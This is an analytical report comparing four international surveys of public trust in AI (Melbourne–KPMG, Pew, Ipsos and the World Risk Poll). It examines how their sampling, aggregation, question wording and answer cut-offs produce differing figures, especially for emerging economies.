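# Nicole Gillespie's surveys of trust in AI compared with Pew, Ipsos and the World Risk Poll

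## The four surveys and how each one is made

Surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence ask people whether they would rely on AI systems, whether AI worries them and whether they want governments to regulate it. Four international series are among the best known. Nicole Gillespie, who holds the Chair in Trust at Melbourne Business School, leads one with funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, runs the second. Ipsos, a market research company, runs the third, the AI Monitor. Gallup conducts the fourth, the World Risk Poll, for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity.

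Headline numbers from the four surveys often appear together. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws on the first three in a single chapter on public opinion. Apart from any difference in question wording, the four surveys differ in who had a chance of answering, when they answered, and what "global" means, so their results are not repeated measurements of one quantity.

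### Gillespie's programme and its funding

The programme began in 2020 with a survey of Australians. It grew to five countries in 2021 and 17 in 2022, and the fourth round surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of that round in April 2025. In this report, "the Melbourne–KPMG study" means the fourth round.

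To measure trends, the team repeated some of its 2022 survey questions in the same 17 countries in 2024. It used fresh samples, so the comparison can show changes in countries but not in individuals' views. The 17 countries are also mostly rich. Only four (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) are emerging economies under the International Monetary Fund classification the team uses. The full 2024–25 study covers 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies.

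KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, in part through a standing research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. Gillespie and her colleague Steve Lockey led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research independently, with feedback from an advisory group of academics and industry experts. The group included three KPMG executives, one of whom was the firm's global head of AI.

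KPMG has a stake in the subject because it sells advice and assurance, and the study advises organisations to build trust through assurance mechanisms, including independent third-party assurance. That is a fair reason to look harder at which questions the team chose and how the report frames the answers. It gives little reason to distrust the percentages, since the team prints its question wording beside many of the results and an outside company supplied the respondents.

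The team does not seem to have published a fifth global round in 2026. In June it was still presenting the 47-country study on its Melbourne Business School page, so the newest figures in the series are almost two years old.

### Panels, quotas and random samples

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Gillespie's team used panels from Dynata, a large commercial supplier, and got between 1,001 and 1,098 completed surveys in each country. Panels like these use quotas, which means the survey company decides in advance how many women, people over 65 and people from each region it needs, and keeps inviting members until it has filled each group.

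The Melbourne–KPMG samples match official statistics on gender, age and region to within five percentage points in most countries. The exceptions mostly involve older people. In eight countries, the panels could not supply enough respondents over 65. The shortfall was worst in Slovenia, where this group made up 11% of the sample instead of 27%. It made up 16% instead of 27% in Greece, and 10% instead of 17% in China. The team also removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed attention checks, which is good practice with paid volunteers.

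Quotas correct a sample only on the traits they cover. A sample can include the right number of women over 65 from the right provinces, but they can still be women who like filling in web forms. That matters for a survey about attitudes to technology, and it probably matters most in poorer countries, where panel members tend to be better educated and more urban than the rest of the population.

For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a source that covers nearly everybody, such as a list of addresses, a map of districts or all possible phone numbers. Nearly everyone therefore has a known chance of selection, which lets pollsters calculate a margin of sampling error. People who never joined a volunteer pool can't be selected from it, so calculating a margin of error for a volunteer sample requires extra assumptions about how closely the volunteers resemble the rest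 of the population.

In Gallup's face-to-face interviews for the 2021 World Risk Poll, the interviewer goes to a preselected starting address, stands with their back to the entrance, turns right and tries the third household along (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). A computer then picks one person aged 15 or over from a list of everyone living there. If that person refuses, the interviewer must move on to another household and may not interview a relative instead.

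The main difference between the surveys is how they recruit people. Pew's American respondents mostly answer online too, and Pew interviews some by telephone. But it recruits them by mailing invitations to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population.

Random recruitment has its own weakness, because most people decline. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report the response rates for Pew's American panel in *How People Around the World View AI*. About 11% of households answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those invited then agreed to join, 35% of those were still active by the time of the AI questions, and just under 90% of the members sampled responded. The cumulative response rate was therefore about 3%. Pew then weights the answers to match the population on many traits, including education, party affiliation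 and how often people use the internet. Its panel therefore differs from a volunteer panel in degree. Both end up with unusually cooperative people, but Pew knows whom it started with and can measure how many it lost at each step.

Gallup has had to use both probability samples and opt-in panels. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) covers the poll's 2025 round, for which Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46. In China it bought access to commercial opt-in panels and set quotas for age, gender, region and education. The foundation describes that one sample as not probability-based. The Melbourne–KPMG study and the Ipsos AI Monitor normally use roughly the method that Gallup used only in China.

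### The four designs

| Survey | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Countries and people | How people answered | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne–KPMG study | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 countries; 48,340 people | Online, volunteer panels with quotas | Adults 18 and over |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Pew Research Center | January to April 2025; United States in March and June | 25 countries; 28,333 people outside the US, plus 3,605 and 5,023 in two US rounds | Telephone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, random-recruited panels in Australia and the US | Adults 18 and over |
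| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | Ipsos | 2026 | 32 countries | Mainly online, volunteer panels | Adults under 75 in most countries |
| World Risk Poll 2021 | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2021 | 121 countries and territories; 125,911 people | Telephone in 69, face to face in 52 | People 15 and over |

Pew chooses its survey method to suit local conditions. It telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and interviewed people in their homes in countries such as India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. In the United States, it asked about trust in regulators in March and about concern and excitement in June, using different samples, so researchers can't relate a person's answers on one topic to their answers on the other. Pew has newer figures from 3,488 adults in June 2026, but only for the United States.

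Ipsos runs the AI Monitor on Global Advisor, its online platform for international polls. In most countries it interviews people from age 16 or 18 up to 74. Ipsos treats its samples as representative of the population under 75 in countries where most people are online. It warns that respondents in many emerging countries are more urban, more educated or better off than average, and it advises reading their answers as the views of the more "connected" part of the public.

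A separate poll, the *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey*, shows most clearly how such panels are filled. For its samples outside the United States, Ipsos (2026) used its own panels, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse other sites. Ipsos notes that this does not rely on a population frame "in the traditional sense". It sets a target for each country, then weights different groups so that the sample resembles the population.

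The World Risk Poll has by far the widest reach. Its 2021 round represents about 94% of the world's population aged 15 and over and includes many low-income countries that the other three surveys don't cover. Gallup usually interviewed about 1,000 people per country, but at least 3,000 each in China and India and about 500 each in Iceland and Jamaica. Because of the pandemic, it had to interview by telephone in 36 countries where it had gone door to door in 2019, so people there without a phone could not be selected.

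The larger problem with this poll is that its AI answers date from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI system. Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup list climate change, extreme weather and disaster warnings among their research priorities for 2025, and mention AI only as a subject added in earlier rounds. Gallup has since taken up AI elsewhere. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe questions on awareness, use and attitudes for Gallup's 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft.

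Dates matter much less when comparing the Melbourne–KPMG study with Pew's survey. Pew started interviewing on 8 January 2025, about a week before Gillespie's team finished. If the two disagree about a country, a change in public mood between them is unlikely to explain it.

### What a "global" figure is

Gillespie's team reports overall results from a sample of roughly 1,000 people in each country, so Latvia counts for as much as India. The team found that 58% of people in the 30 advanced economies and 80% in the 17 emerging ones use AI regularly. Weighting all 47 countries equally gives an average of 66%, which matches the team's overall figure. That figure therefore depends on how many countries of each kind the study includes, and adding five more emerging economies would have raised it.

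Pew reports a median across countries. It ranks the 25 countries by percentage and takes the thirteenth, so a single extreme country has little effect on the result. Pew takes the median separately for each answer, and the middle country for "a lot" may differ from the middle country for "a little", which is one reason the medians for a question may not add up to 100%. Ipsos publishes a country average, which gives every country the same weight regardless of its sample size or population, and cautions that this is not a total for the world.

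Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports many of its findings as shares of the combined population of 121 countries and territories. China therefore has to count several thousand times as much as Iceland in these findings, although Gallup interviewed only about six times as many people in China.

These can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a survey covers three countries and asks whether people are worried about AI.

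| Country | Adults | People interviewed | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | 1,000 | 30% |
| B | 20 million | 1,000 | 40% |
| C | 160 million | 1,000 | 80% |

The same opinions can produce a figure anywhere from 40% to 71%, depending on how the results are combined. The country average is 50%, and pooling all 3,000 interviews also gives 50% because the samples are the same size. The median is 40%, the result for country B. Weighted by population, the figure is 71%, because 142 million of the 200 million people are worried (6 million in A, 8 million in B and 128 million in C). If the pollster had interviewed 3,000 people in C, as Gallup does in its largest countries, and pooled all the interviews without weights, the result would have been 62%.

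The same pattern appears in real data. Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI. The plain average of the national figures is 33%, so the first two methods give nearly the same result here. Weighting the countries by population lowers the figure to roughly a quarter, mostly because India, with well over a billion people, is at 14%.

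A difference between two surveys' global figures can therefore reflect at least two things, people's opinions and how each figure was calculated. Comparing results for a single country removes the effect of the global calculation. Pew and Gillespie's Melbourne–KPMG study can be compared this way in 23 countries, because the study's 47 countries include all of Pew's 25 except Indonesia and Kenya.

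## Trust and worry: what each survey asks and counts

Comparing one country at a time removes the averaging problem, but the pollsters still ask different questions. Each also decides which answers to count as "trusting" or "worried", and that decision alone can move a result by more than 30 points.

### Three figures for trust from one survey

The Melbourne–KPMG study found that 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems, 58% see them as trustworthy and 72% accept their use. All three figures come from the same respondents in the same weeks, so differences in sample or timing can't explain the gaps.

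Gillespie and colleagues measured willingness to trust by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, to share information about themselves with it, and simply to trust it. People answered on a seven-point scale, and the team counted "somewhat willing" and anything stronger. To measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a belief about the systems, the team asked people how much they agreed that, for example, most AI applications are safe and secure to use. This scale also had seven points, and the team counted "somewhat agree" and above.

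The cut-offs match, so the 12-point gap between the two must come from what the team asked or from the agree–disagree format. The team argues that people are less willing to rely on a system than to think well of it because only relying on it exposes them to risk. That seems right, since someone can believe a diagnostic system is accurate and still not want to give it their medical history. People also distinguish between kinds of trustworthiness, with 65% believing in AI's technical ability but only 52% in its safety and ethics.

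For acceptance, the team used a five-point scale and counted the top three answers, "moderately", "highly" and "completely". These include the middle of the scale, while the top three answers on the seven-point trust scale do not. If the team had counted the middle answer on both scales, 65% would be willing to trust AI and 72% would accept it. Leaving it out of both gives 46% and 33%, which would make people look more willing to trust AI than to accept it. There is a case for treating the scales differently, since someone who "moderately" accepts AI does accept it to a degree, while someone "neither willing nor unwilling" to trust it hasn't taken a position. Still, the 26-point gap between the published figures is due more to the cut-offs than to a difference in opinion.

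The team's headline figure of 54% of people being "wary" of trusting AI combines the 35% who are unwilling to trust it with the 19% who are neutral. It would be just as accurate to report that more people are willing to trust AI (46%) than unwilling (35%).

The team randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects and showed them a short description of it. Willingness to trust was 52% for AI in healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) and 42% for AI that helps employers hire and promote staff. Because the assignment was random, the ten-point gap between healthcare and hiring reflects the subject rather than the people asked, though the descriptions may account for part of it. Respondents in the healthcare group read that AI improves the diagnosis of diseases such as cancer and that doctors use it to inform their decisions.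 Those in the hiring group read, among other things, that the system predicts who is likely to quit. The overall figure of 46% is an average of the four groups, and without healthcare it would be about 44%.

Ipsos asks about narrower kinds of trust. In 2025, 55% of its respondents agreed that they trust AI not to discriminate against any group, and 48% that they trust companies using AI to protect their personal data, according to Stanford HAI. The nearest equivalent in the Melbourne–KPMG study is the 52% who see AI as safe and ethical, a measure that covers fairness and privacy. The figures are close, although the surveys cover different countries. Neither Ipsos item is comparable to the 46%, because neither measures whether people would rely on AI.

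Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trust to regulate AI, and the answers depend heavily on what they think of the governments concerned. Its published results include no question about trust in AI itself.

### Worried, excited or both

| Survey | What people answered | What the pollster counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne–KPMG study | How far they feel worried, and separately how far they feel excited, about AI or one use of it | "Moderately", "very" or "extremely" on a five-point scale | 61% worried, 60% excited |
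| Ipsos AI Monitor 2025 | Whether products and services using AI make them nervous, and separately whether they make them excited | Agreement with each statement | 53% nervous, 52% excited |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both | One choice of three | Medians of 34% more concerned, 42% equally, 16% more excited |

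The Melbourne–KPMG and Ipsos questions let people report both worry and excitement. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, the shares reporting each feeling (61% and 60%) add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of people must have felt both. Ipsos' latest round, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, and that the same people often feel both.

Small differences in method can change whether excitement or nervousness about AI comes out ahead. The 2025 averages in the table, from Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, show more people nervous than excited. Stanford HAI reports 53% excited and 52% nervous for the same survey round, probably because its figures include Chinese data that Ipsos supplied separately, and people in China are unusually excited about AI.

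Pew asks people to weigh their concern against their excitement. The Melbourne–KPMG study would count someone who is very worried and fairly excited in both totals, but Pew would count them only as "more concerned". Poushter and colleagues report that the largest group in 15 of the 25 countries chose "equally concerned and excited". Adding this group to those who are more concerned, and separately to those who are more excited, gives a rough idea of how many people feel any concern or any excitement.

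| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Any concern (recoded) | Any excitement (recoded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 88% | 48% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 87% | 51% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 90% | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 85% | 59% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 83% | 71% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 58% | 55% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 77% | 83% |

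Across all 25 countries, the recoded medians are 81% for concern and 59% for excitement. Recoding raises the share of people who appear concerned from a third to four-fifths. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody answered the recoded question. Some people who chose "equally" may feel very little of either emotion, and some who are "more concerned" may also be a bit excited, so the recoded figures could be too high or too low.

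### The case of Japan

In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 70% of people in Japan are worried about AI. In Pew's survey, 28% are more concerned than excited.

Most of that gap comes from people who are equally concerned and excited. Pew's 28% excludes this group, which is 55% of respondents. Including them gives 83%, above Gillespie's figure. Both surveys also find more worry than excitement. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 70% are worried and 37% are excited. In Pew's, 28% are more concerned than excited and 16% are more excited than concerned.

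The excitement figures are harder to reconcile, because the recoding makes 71% of Japanese adults excited, almost twice Gillespie's 37%. If both samples describe the same population, no more than 37% can feel both worry and excitement at least moderately. So a third or more of Pew's middle group in Japan must feel at least one of the two less than moderately. Many of them may be slightly excited, and others may have picked the middle answer because it was the easiest to give.

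Survey researchers call the habit of choosing the middle answer midpoint responding. Gillespie's team counts "moderately", the middle of its scale, as worried, while Pew does not count its middle answer as "more concerned". A person who always chooses the middle would therefore add to Gillespie's 70% but not to Pew's 28%.

Japanese respondents show some sign of choosing the midpoint out of habit. When Gillespie's team asked whether existing rules on AI are adequate, 27% of Japanese answers were neutral, compared with 17% in the United States and 14% in Australia. South Korea, which has the largest middle group in Pew's survey, was also fairly high at 25%. Greece doesn't fit the pattern, with 27% neutral answers but only 39% in Pew's middle group. Midpoint responding can't account for most of Japan's worry, because anyone who ticked "moderately" out of habit would also have counted as excited,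 and only 37% of the Japanese sample did.

### Cut-offs and the habit of agreeing

A stricter cut-off would probably make the share of Japanese respondents counted as worried much lower than 70%. Their average worry score is 3.1 out of 5, just above "moderately", which suggests that many of those counted are only moderately worried. The Melbourne–KPMG study's results would then look more like Pew's.

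But lowering every country's figure would not put the countries in Pew's order. Japan's average worry in the Gillespie survey is slightly higher than America's (3.0) and Britain's (2.9), yet its share of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey is far lower than theirs. Across the 13 countries with both a Pew result and a published worry average from Gillespie's team, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure is rough because the worry averages are rounded and lie close together.

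Pew's results fit better with another question in the Melbourne–KPMG study, which asks people how the benefits of AI compare with the risks for them personally. In the same 13 countries, the share who think the benefits outweigh the risks tends to be lower where Pew's "more concerned" share is higher, with a correlation of about −0.65. The closer fit makes sense because both questions ask people to weigh good against bad. Gillespie's worry question asks only about the bad, and someone can be quite worried about AI but even more excited. The question on benefits and risks is therefore better than the one on worry for checking Pew's findings against Gillespie's, even though "worried" sounds more like "concerned".

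Ipsos's questions have a different weakness. Ipsos measures both nervousness and excitement by agreement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which researchers call acquiescence. Acquiescence may raise both figures everywhere, but it did not drive the 2025 results, because countries with many habitual agreers would then have scored high on both. Stanford HAI plotted the two measures against each other and found North American and European countries mostly low on excitement and high on nervousness. China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of people there were nervous. The latest British figures, in Ipsos's *The British reserve*, are 62% nervous and 29% excited, against an average of 50% nervous across 32 countries. People who agreed with every statement could not produce the British gap between nervousness and excitement.

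Gillespie's emotion questions avoid acquiescence by asking "to what extent" people feel something. Some of the team's other questions ask for agreement, and acquiescence may well have affected the answers. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, majorities agreed that AI regulation is needed, that the existing rules are adequate and that there is already too much regulation. A person could hold all three views, but it would be surprising if so many did.

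### Where the surveys agree

The survey results are much more consistent on which countries are wary. The United States, Australia and Canada are all in the top six of Pew's 25 countries for the share of people who are more concerned than excited, and Canada has the smallest share of mainly excited people, at 9%. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 41% of people in the United States, 36% in Australia and 34% in Canada are willing to trust AI, all below the 46% average. Australia also has the smallest share of people among the 47 countries who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, at 30%, compared with 32% in Canada and 35% in the United States.

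Ipsos reports the comparison mainly by region. It finds that people in North America and Europe are more nervous on average, while people in Asia and Latin America are more excited. People in English-speaking countries are more likely than others to disagree that AI's benefits outweigh its harm to the environment.

The United States, Australia and Canada stand out more for low enthusiasm than for high worry. Average worry is 3.0 in the United States and Australia and 3.1 in Canada, compared with 3.0 across all 17 countries in Gillespie's trend data. The lower enthusiasm shows up in answers to any question where people weigh enthusiasm against worry.

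### Changes since 2022

Worry has risen in every series that began before the release of ChatGPT. In the 17 countries that Gillespie's team surveyed twice, the share of people who were worried rose from 49% in late 2022 to 62% in late 2024. It rose in 15 of those countries, and Brazil had one of the largest increases, from 49% to 75%. Over the same period, the share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% across the 17 countries, and from 43% to 21% in Japan.

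These percentages make the change look larger than the underlying answers do. Average worry in the 17 countries rose only from 2.6 to 3.0 on the five-point scale, but the answers shifted around "moderately", which is where the team's cut-off lies.

Ipsos recorded a rise of the same size, with average nervousness going from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The exact match is partly luck, since the two surveys cover different countries and Ipsos's own list of countries changed over the years. But because Ipsos asks every year, its results show that the whole increase came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Nervousness was then 50% in 2024, 52% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. Ipsos links the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT and finds that attitudes have shifted little since. Gillespie's team has only two readings, one on each side of the jump. Its figures fit a single shock that was over by the end of 2023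 as well as they fit a steady loss of confidence, which is how they are often read.

Gillespie's surveys and Ipsos's show opposite trends in how people view AI's benefits. Gillespie's team found that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos found that the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Changes in which countries were surveyed can't fully explain the difference, because the opposite trends also appear within individual countries.

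| Country | Ipsos: change in share seeing more benefits than drawbacks, 2022 to 2025 | Gillespie's team: average rating of benefits against risks, 2022 and 2024 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | up 12 points | 4.1, then 3.8 |
| France | up 10 points | 4.1, then 3.7 |
| China | up 9 points | 5.4, then 5.2 |
| Great Britain / UK | up 5 points | 4.0, then 3.8 |

Dates don't explain it either. Ipsos's average had already reached 55% in its 2024 round, before Gillespie's team went back into the field.

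Wording is the more likely cause. Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which by 2025 would have made many people think of chatbots. Gillespie's trend figures cover AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring, but not generative AI, because the team did not ask about it in 2022. People who had come to find a chatbot useful could therefore raise the Ipsos figure much more than Gillespie's. "Risks" may also make people think of things that could go wrong in future, while "drawbacks" suggests faults in products they already use. Nobody seems to have put both questions to the same sample, so this is a guess, but it is more plausible than Germans becoming both fonder of AI and more doubtful about it.

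Pew has trend data only for the United States. It found that 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in June 2026. The rise from 50% in 2025 is small enough to be sampling error. The shift is clearer among young adults. Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that their concern has kept growing and their excitement has fallen.

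## Why surveys disagree about poorer countries

Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies are willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies are also more likely to accept AI (84% against 65%) and to be excited about it (74% against 51%). Ipsos also finds more enthusiasm in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, however, people in some of the world's poorest regions were the most likely to expect harm from AI.

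For that poll, Gallup's interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". They then asked whether it would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years". Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 39% of people worldwide expected mostly help and 28% mostly harm. Another 30% gave no view (22% had no opinion and 8% did not know).

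In Eastern Africa, 51% of respondents expected AI to do mostly harm and 22% expected it to mostly help. Pessimists also outnumbered optimists in the other three African regions and, more narrowly, in Southern Asia (36% to 31%) and Latin America (34% to 30%). In Northern and Western Europe, 48% expected help and 27% harm. Respondents in Eastern Asia were the most hopeful, with 57% expecting help and 13% harm.

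The two surveys agree about China, which accounts for most of Eastern Asia's population. In the 2021 poll, 56% of people in China expected AI mostly to help, and in the Melbourne–KPMG study China is among the most trusting countries. The surveys disagree about Africa, South Asia and Latin America.

Both rounds of the World Risk Poll with published AI results came before ChatGPT, and their results hardly differ. In 2019, 40% of respondents expected AI to help and 30% expected it to harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation does not seem to have published later AI results. Its report *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) tracks people's experience of harm across the 2021, 2023 and 2025 rounds, but it compares hazards such as traffic accidents, violent crime and unsafe water. Gallup interviewed 143,000 people in 140 countries for the 2025 round, according to the foundation's *Global concern about climate change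 reaches record high*. Repeating the AI question in a round of that size would have settled much of the argument.

### Who answered in India and Nigeria

In the Melbourne–KPMG sample for India, 87% of people had a university degree and 64% had some training in AI. Of the whole sample, 92% said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months, and 76% were willing to trust AI systems.

Pew interviewed people in their homes in India, at most a few months later. Poushter and colleagues report that 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% a little and 35% nothing at all, while 19% gave no answer. When Pew asked whether AI made people more concerned or more excited, 26% gave no answer.

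These two sets of figures cannot both describe Indian adults. The 35% in Pew's survey who had never heard of AI can't be using it intentionally, so at most 65% of Indian adults could be, even if everyone who gave no answer is a regular user. The Melbourne–KPMG figure is 27 points higher than that.

Nigeria is similar. In the Melbourne–KPMG sample, 78% of Nigerian respondents had a degree, 92% used AI and 79% were willing to trust it, the highest trust in the study. In Pew's survey, 32% of Nigerians had heard nothing about AI, and 20% did not answer when asked whether they were concerned or excited about it.

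The same check is possible in all 23 countries that both surveys cover. Reported use is above the ceiling in seven of them, all emerging economies.

| Country | Graduates in the Melbourne–KPMG sample | Use AI at least every few months (Melbourne–KPMG) | Highest use possible given Pew's result | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87% | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| Nigeria | 78% | 92% | 68% | 24 points |
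| South Africa | 46% | 83% | 66% | 17 points |
| Brazil | 48% | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Türkiye | 64% | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| Mexico | 57% | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| Argentina | 38% | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

The last three excesses are small enough to be sampling error. But many people who have heard "a little" about AI don't use it every few months, so the real overstatement is probably larger in all seven countries. In the other 16 countries, which include all 14 advanced economies, reported use is at least 14 points below the ceiling. The online panels may still be inaccurate there, but this test can't detect it.

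People who use AI without knowing the term are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Some may use a chatbot inside a messaging app and could tell Pew they had heard nothing about "artificial intelligence", but Gillespie's team asked about "AI tools" by name, so these people would be unlikely to report using them.

The test covers use of AI, while the dispute is about trust, but the two are related. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between them, so a sample with too many users probably also has too many people who trust AI. The six samples with the most graduates (India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, China and Saudi Arabia) also come from the six countries that the team singles out for high trust. Education can't fully explain the differences in trust, because South Korea's sample had almost as many graduates as Saudi Arabia's (73% against 74%) but far lower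 trust (4.1 against 4.6 on the seven-point scale). South Africa matched Saudi Arabia on trust with only 46% graduates.

### What controls for age and education can and cannot do

Gillespie and colleagues say that their samples in emerging economies tend to include too many university-educated people, and that respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. To test whether this could have produced the differences between countries, they controlled for age and education using a multivariate analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for other traits. The differences between countries, and between advanced and emerging economies, remained large enough to count as meaningful under the team's own thresholds.

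The gap in trust between Indians and Germans in the sample didn't shrink when the team compared people with similar education. This answers the objection that the Indians trusted AI more only because more of them had degrees. Educated, connected Indians do seem to trust AI more than educated, connected Germans.

The controls cannot show what everyone else in India thinks. The model uses respondents' answers to estimate how trust varies with education, then estimates each country's trust as if all the samples had the same mix of education levels. Only 8% of the Indian sample, about 80 people, had no qualification beyond secondary school, and only about ten of them had left school at lower secondary level or earlier. These few people represent hundreds of millions of adults, and the model includes no answers from people without internet access.

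This matters because the World Risk Poll suggests that people with the same schooling think differently about AI depending on whether they are online. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 44% of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help, compared with 28% of those without. The difference held within levels of education. Among people with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI mostly to help, rising to 43% among those with internet access. In 2021 fewer than a third of people in Southern Asia, Eastern Africa and Central and Western Africa had been online in the previous month. The share has surely risen since, but an online panel would still miss many people there.

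The same poll gives a rough idea of how much an online, educated sample could raise the results. Among people who consider religion important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI mostly to help. Among those who also had internet access and post-secondary education, 47% did. For people who don't consider religion important, the figure rose from 48% to 64%. Choosing only educated people with internet access therefore adds about 15 points in each group, close to the 18-point gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. The comparison is loose because the poll asked a different question, and the rise is partly due to educated people with internet access living disproportionately in more hopeful countries. Still, it shows that selection could account for a large part of the gap.

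In 2021 people without internet access were only slightly more likely than those with it to expect harm from AI (32% against 26%), so the people whom online surveys miss are not necessarily hostile to it. The gap was larger for having no opinion or giving no answer (38% against 27%). In India, 46% of adults told Pew they had heard of AI. If the survey figure of 76% willing to trust AI is right for that group, its willing members make up 35% of all adults. The national figure could then be anywhere between 35% and 89%, depending on the other 54% of adults, many of whom probably have no attitude to AI for a survey to measure.

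Gillespie and colleagues also cite a survey by Ipsos for Google, which found high use of AI and positive attitudes in emerging economies, particularly Nigeria. For the latest round of that survey, in autumn 2025, Ipsos also recruited people online in India and Nigeria, and weighted the results by education only "where available". In the United States it used a panel recruited at random, so the comparison between Americans and Nigerians mixes two kinds of sample. If Ipsos recruited people in the same way for the earlier round that Gillespie's team cites, both surveys left out the same part of the population, and their agreement adds little support for the findings.

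### Which countries, which year and which question

The surveys disagree partly because they covered different countries. For the Melbourne–KPMG study, Gillespie's team surveyed three African countries, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. None is in Eastern Africa, so the study could not measure the pessimism that the 2021 World Risk Poll found there. In that poll, 62% of people in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda expected AI mostly to do harm.

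The team also selected countries partly for their leadership in AI. Most ranked at or near the top of their region on an index of how ready governments are to use it. This is sensible for studying adoption, but it probably makes the emerging group more enthusiastic than a random selection of emerging economies would be. The selection can't explain the results for places that both surveys cover, though. Nigeria has the highest trust in Gillespie's study, and it is by far the most populous country in Central and Western Africa, where more people expected harm than help in 2021 (37% to 30%). India is likewise by far the most populous country in Southern Asia.

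The gap existed before ChatGPT. The four emerging economies in Gillespie's 2022 survey, which came just before ChatGPT's release, had the four highest scores for willingness to rely on AI systems. India scored 5.4 out of 7, China 5.3, Brazil 5.0 and South Africa 4.7, while the highest score in an advanced economy was Singapore's 4.4.

The clearest evidence that the question asked affects the results comes from two rich countries. In the 2021 poll, Finland and Japan were among the most hopeful countries, with 67% and 62% expecting AI mostly to help. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, they have the lowest trust of all 47 countries, at 25% and 28%. Leaving out people who are offline can't explain the difference, because nearly everyone in both countries has internet access. The time between the surveys can't explain Finland's result either, because Finland already ranked last of the 17 countries surveyed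 in 2022, with a score of 3.4 out of 7.

A Finn can consistently expect AI to be good for Finland over 20 years and still refuse to give it personal data. Someone in Nigeria or Kenya may hold the reverse view, finding a chatbot useful today but expecting AI to hurt the country in the long run. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people in countries that develop a new technology expect to share in the wealth it creates, while people in countries that only buy it may expect mostly disruption. If so, the Eastern African answers largely reflect people's views on who will gain from AI, which Gillespie's questions about relying on a system and sharing data with it don't measure. The poll's wording may also have added to the pessimism, since robots that make their own decisions sound more threatening than the medical and office systems Gillespie's team described.

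Pew's survey helps separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the question, because it uses random samples and asks how people feel now. In the nine emerging economies that Pew and the Melbourne–KPMG study both cover, a median of 33% of people are more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in the 14 advanced economies they share. A median of about 16% are mainly excited in both groups, and excluding people who gave no answer raises the emerging figure only to 18%. In the same 23 countries, the Melbourne–KPMG study found that average trust in AI was 4.5 out of 7 in the emerging economies and 3.8 in the advanced ones.

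Most of the extra enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies disappears in Pew's random samples. This suggests that the online panels exaggerate it, although Pew's choice between concern and excitement is also a different measure from trust. People in poorer countries don't appear unusually fearful in Pew's results either.

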